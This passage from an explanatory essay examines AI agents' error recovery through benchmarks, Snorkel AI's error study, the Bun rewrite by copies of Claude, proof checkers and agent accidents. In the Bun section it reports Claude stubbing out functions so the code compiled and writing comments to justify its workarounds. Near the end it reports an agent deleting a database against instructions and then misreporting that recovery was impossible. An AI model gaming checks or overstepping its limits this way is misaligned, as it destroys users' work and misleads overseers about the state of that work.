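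This supports the view that recovery is a separate ability, and that measuring only success from a clean start would miss it. It is less clear what the ability consists of. A model might recover well by ignoring the misleading text in a failed attempt, or by using the attempt's clues about what doesn't work. Recovery may also be easier when another model made the failed attempt, since models often reject a claim from outside that they would accept in their own reasoning.

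Other benchmarks test how agents handle problems they didn't cause. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can find another way when a plan fails for reasons beyond their control. *ContinuityBench* interrupts an agent partway through a task, then has it resume from the half-finished state with different amounts of information about what happened before. An agent that does badly without this information but well with it can do the work, but has trouble finding out what has been done and what remains, as a person can after returning from a holiday.

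Snorkel AI, a company that supplies training data, examined errors that arose naturally in 1,805 runs by eight leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 99 coding tasks. It used a language model to label about 4,000 errors. Successful runs contained an average of 2.09 errors and failed runs 2.71. In the successful runs, agents recovered from 95.0% of their errors.

Snorkel AI concludes that recovering from errors, rather than avoiding them, distinguishes successful runs from failed ones. The figures don't quite establish this. A run can succeed only if the agent gets past every error that matters, so sorting the runs by success partly explains the high recovery rate among the successful ones. Some of the listed error types, such as calling a command that doesn't exist, also produce an error message, so the agent only has to react to the error, not detect it.

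Still, agents made and then got past thousands of errors, so it is hard to maintain that models don't repair their errors. The error messages may well have been the main reason for these recoveries, but the same would then be true when a programmer relies on them.

### A million lines of code

In May 2026, the engineer Jarred Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. The rewrite took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he is not a neutral observer. But his account describes what went wrong in unusual detail and shows who or what caught each kind of error.

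One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for faults in the translation, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but none of the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner's reason was that whoever writes code is inclined to accept it. Trouche's participants often rejected their own arguments when they thought a stranger had made them, which suggests that this precaution would help people too.

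| What caught the errors | What it caught |
|---|---|
| Reviewing copies of Claude | Faults in code that the compiler accepted, such as releasing the same memory twice |
| The Rust compiler | About 16,000 errors after the first translation |
| Bun's existing tests | Failures in 972 test files, reduced to 23 within two days and later to none |
| Sumner | Copies of Claude disrupting each other's work, and "fixes" that only hid an error |
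| Found after he accepted the code | 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) |

The reviewing copies caught errors without the compiler or the tests, including some subtle ones. In one case, the translated code handed a piece of memory to another part of the program to release later, but immediately released it itself. Sumner does not count the errors the reviewers found or the false alarms they raised, so we can't calculate their fix rate or break rate. He also didn't try the project without the reviewers.

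The compiler and the tests gave the models a reliable sign that an error remained, which rereading could not provide. Bun's tests were particularly useful because they were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check both the old program and the new one. On one platform, the tests made almost 1.4 million separate checks.

Even reliable feedback does not guarantee a real repair. When Sumner asked Claude to get every part of the program to compile, it replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. Claude also began to write long comments explaining why its workarounds were acceptable. Sumner noticed both habits and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The models could enforce this rule, and the problem stopped within a few hours, but a person had to notice that they needed it.

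Most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, an instruction inside a certain kind of check always runs, but in Rust, the release version of the program leaves out both the check and the instruction. One line of Bun therefore worked during development but silently did nothing in the release. This is a mistake rather than a slip, since the translator wrote what it meant to write. A reviewer comparing the two lines could easily share the false belief that they were equivalent, especially if the reviewer was a copy of the same model.

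Another regression began as an omission, a type of error that people also detect few of in their own work. The translated code set a limit to 64. Claude noted in a comment that this value was temporary, but the note did not lead to a repair. As a result, the number of file names that Bun could handle fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

By July, Bun's developers had fixed all 19 regressions that Sumner calls "known". There may be others that nobody has found, but the program has had plenty of use. Anthropic's coding tool has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his installation.

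### Proofs and checkers

Developers use a similar cycle for mathematics. One model writes a proof, a second checks it for gaps, and the first revises it until the checker finds nothing wrong. The system's reliability depends on the checker. If the checker is also a language model, it may miss a gap for the same reason the first model did, or it may flag a correct step and lead the first model to introduce an error.

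A proof assistant such as Lean avoids most of this. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so the author can keep trying until a proof passes, with almost no risk of stopping at an invalid one. This comes close to the perfect verifier in the formal account. But Lean checks the proof only against the theorem as written in its language. If that statement doesn't match what the mathematician meant, Lean can accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

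### When people do the recovering

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The data it published also showed how often people had to step in. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention in the previous six months. (Fortune (2026) describes them as tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* agrees with eWeek.)

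These successes are not comparable with METR's, in which an agent has to recover by itself. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks, but people intervene in more than half of those successes, it succeeds without help on less than 35% of tasks. Its unaided success rate could be higher, because it might have completed some of the tasks in which people intervened without their help.

Some interventions correct nothing. A researcher might answer a question, grant a permission or change her mind about what she wants. When there is a problem, either the agent or the researcher may detect it. The agent may recognise that it is stuck and ask for help, which is a sensible way to recover, or the researcher may notice that it has spent an hour on the wrong experiment. The published figure combines all these cases. It also lacks a human comparison, and few supervisors would expect an intern to work for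 a whole day without asking a question.

### Errors that cannot be undone

An agent's ability to correct its mistakes is of little use if it has destroyed what it would need to correct them. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes two such accidents. In one, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI deleted the files of a user who was trying it out, and could not restore them. The user later removed his account of what happened, so the case is not as well documented as it could be.

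In the other, an agent deleted a user's database, although he had told it not to change anything. It then told him that the data was gone for good and that he could not restore an earlier version. He tried anyway, and it worked. The agent was therefore also wrong about whether its first error could be undone, and if the user had believed it, he would have lost the data permanently.

The best protection against irreversible errors is to block the action or keep a backup. Sumner learned this about two minutes into the full translation of Bun. The copies of Claude were sharing the same files, and one of them ran a command that discards all changes not yet saved to the project's history, including the other copies' changes. Rather than rely on the models to notice and repair the damage, he stopped the work and changed their instructions to forbid that command and any other in the same tool that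 did more than save a specific file.
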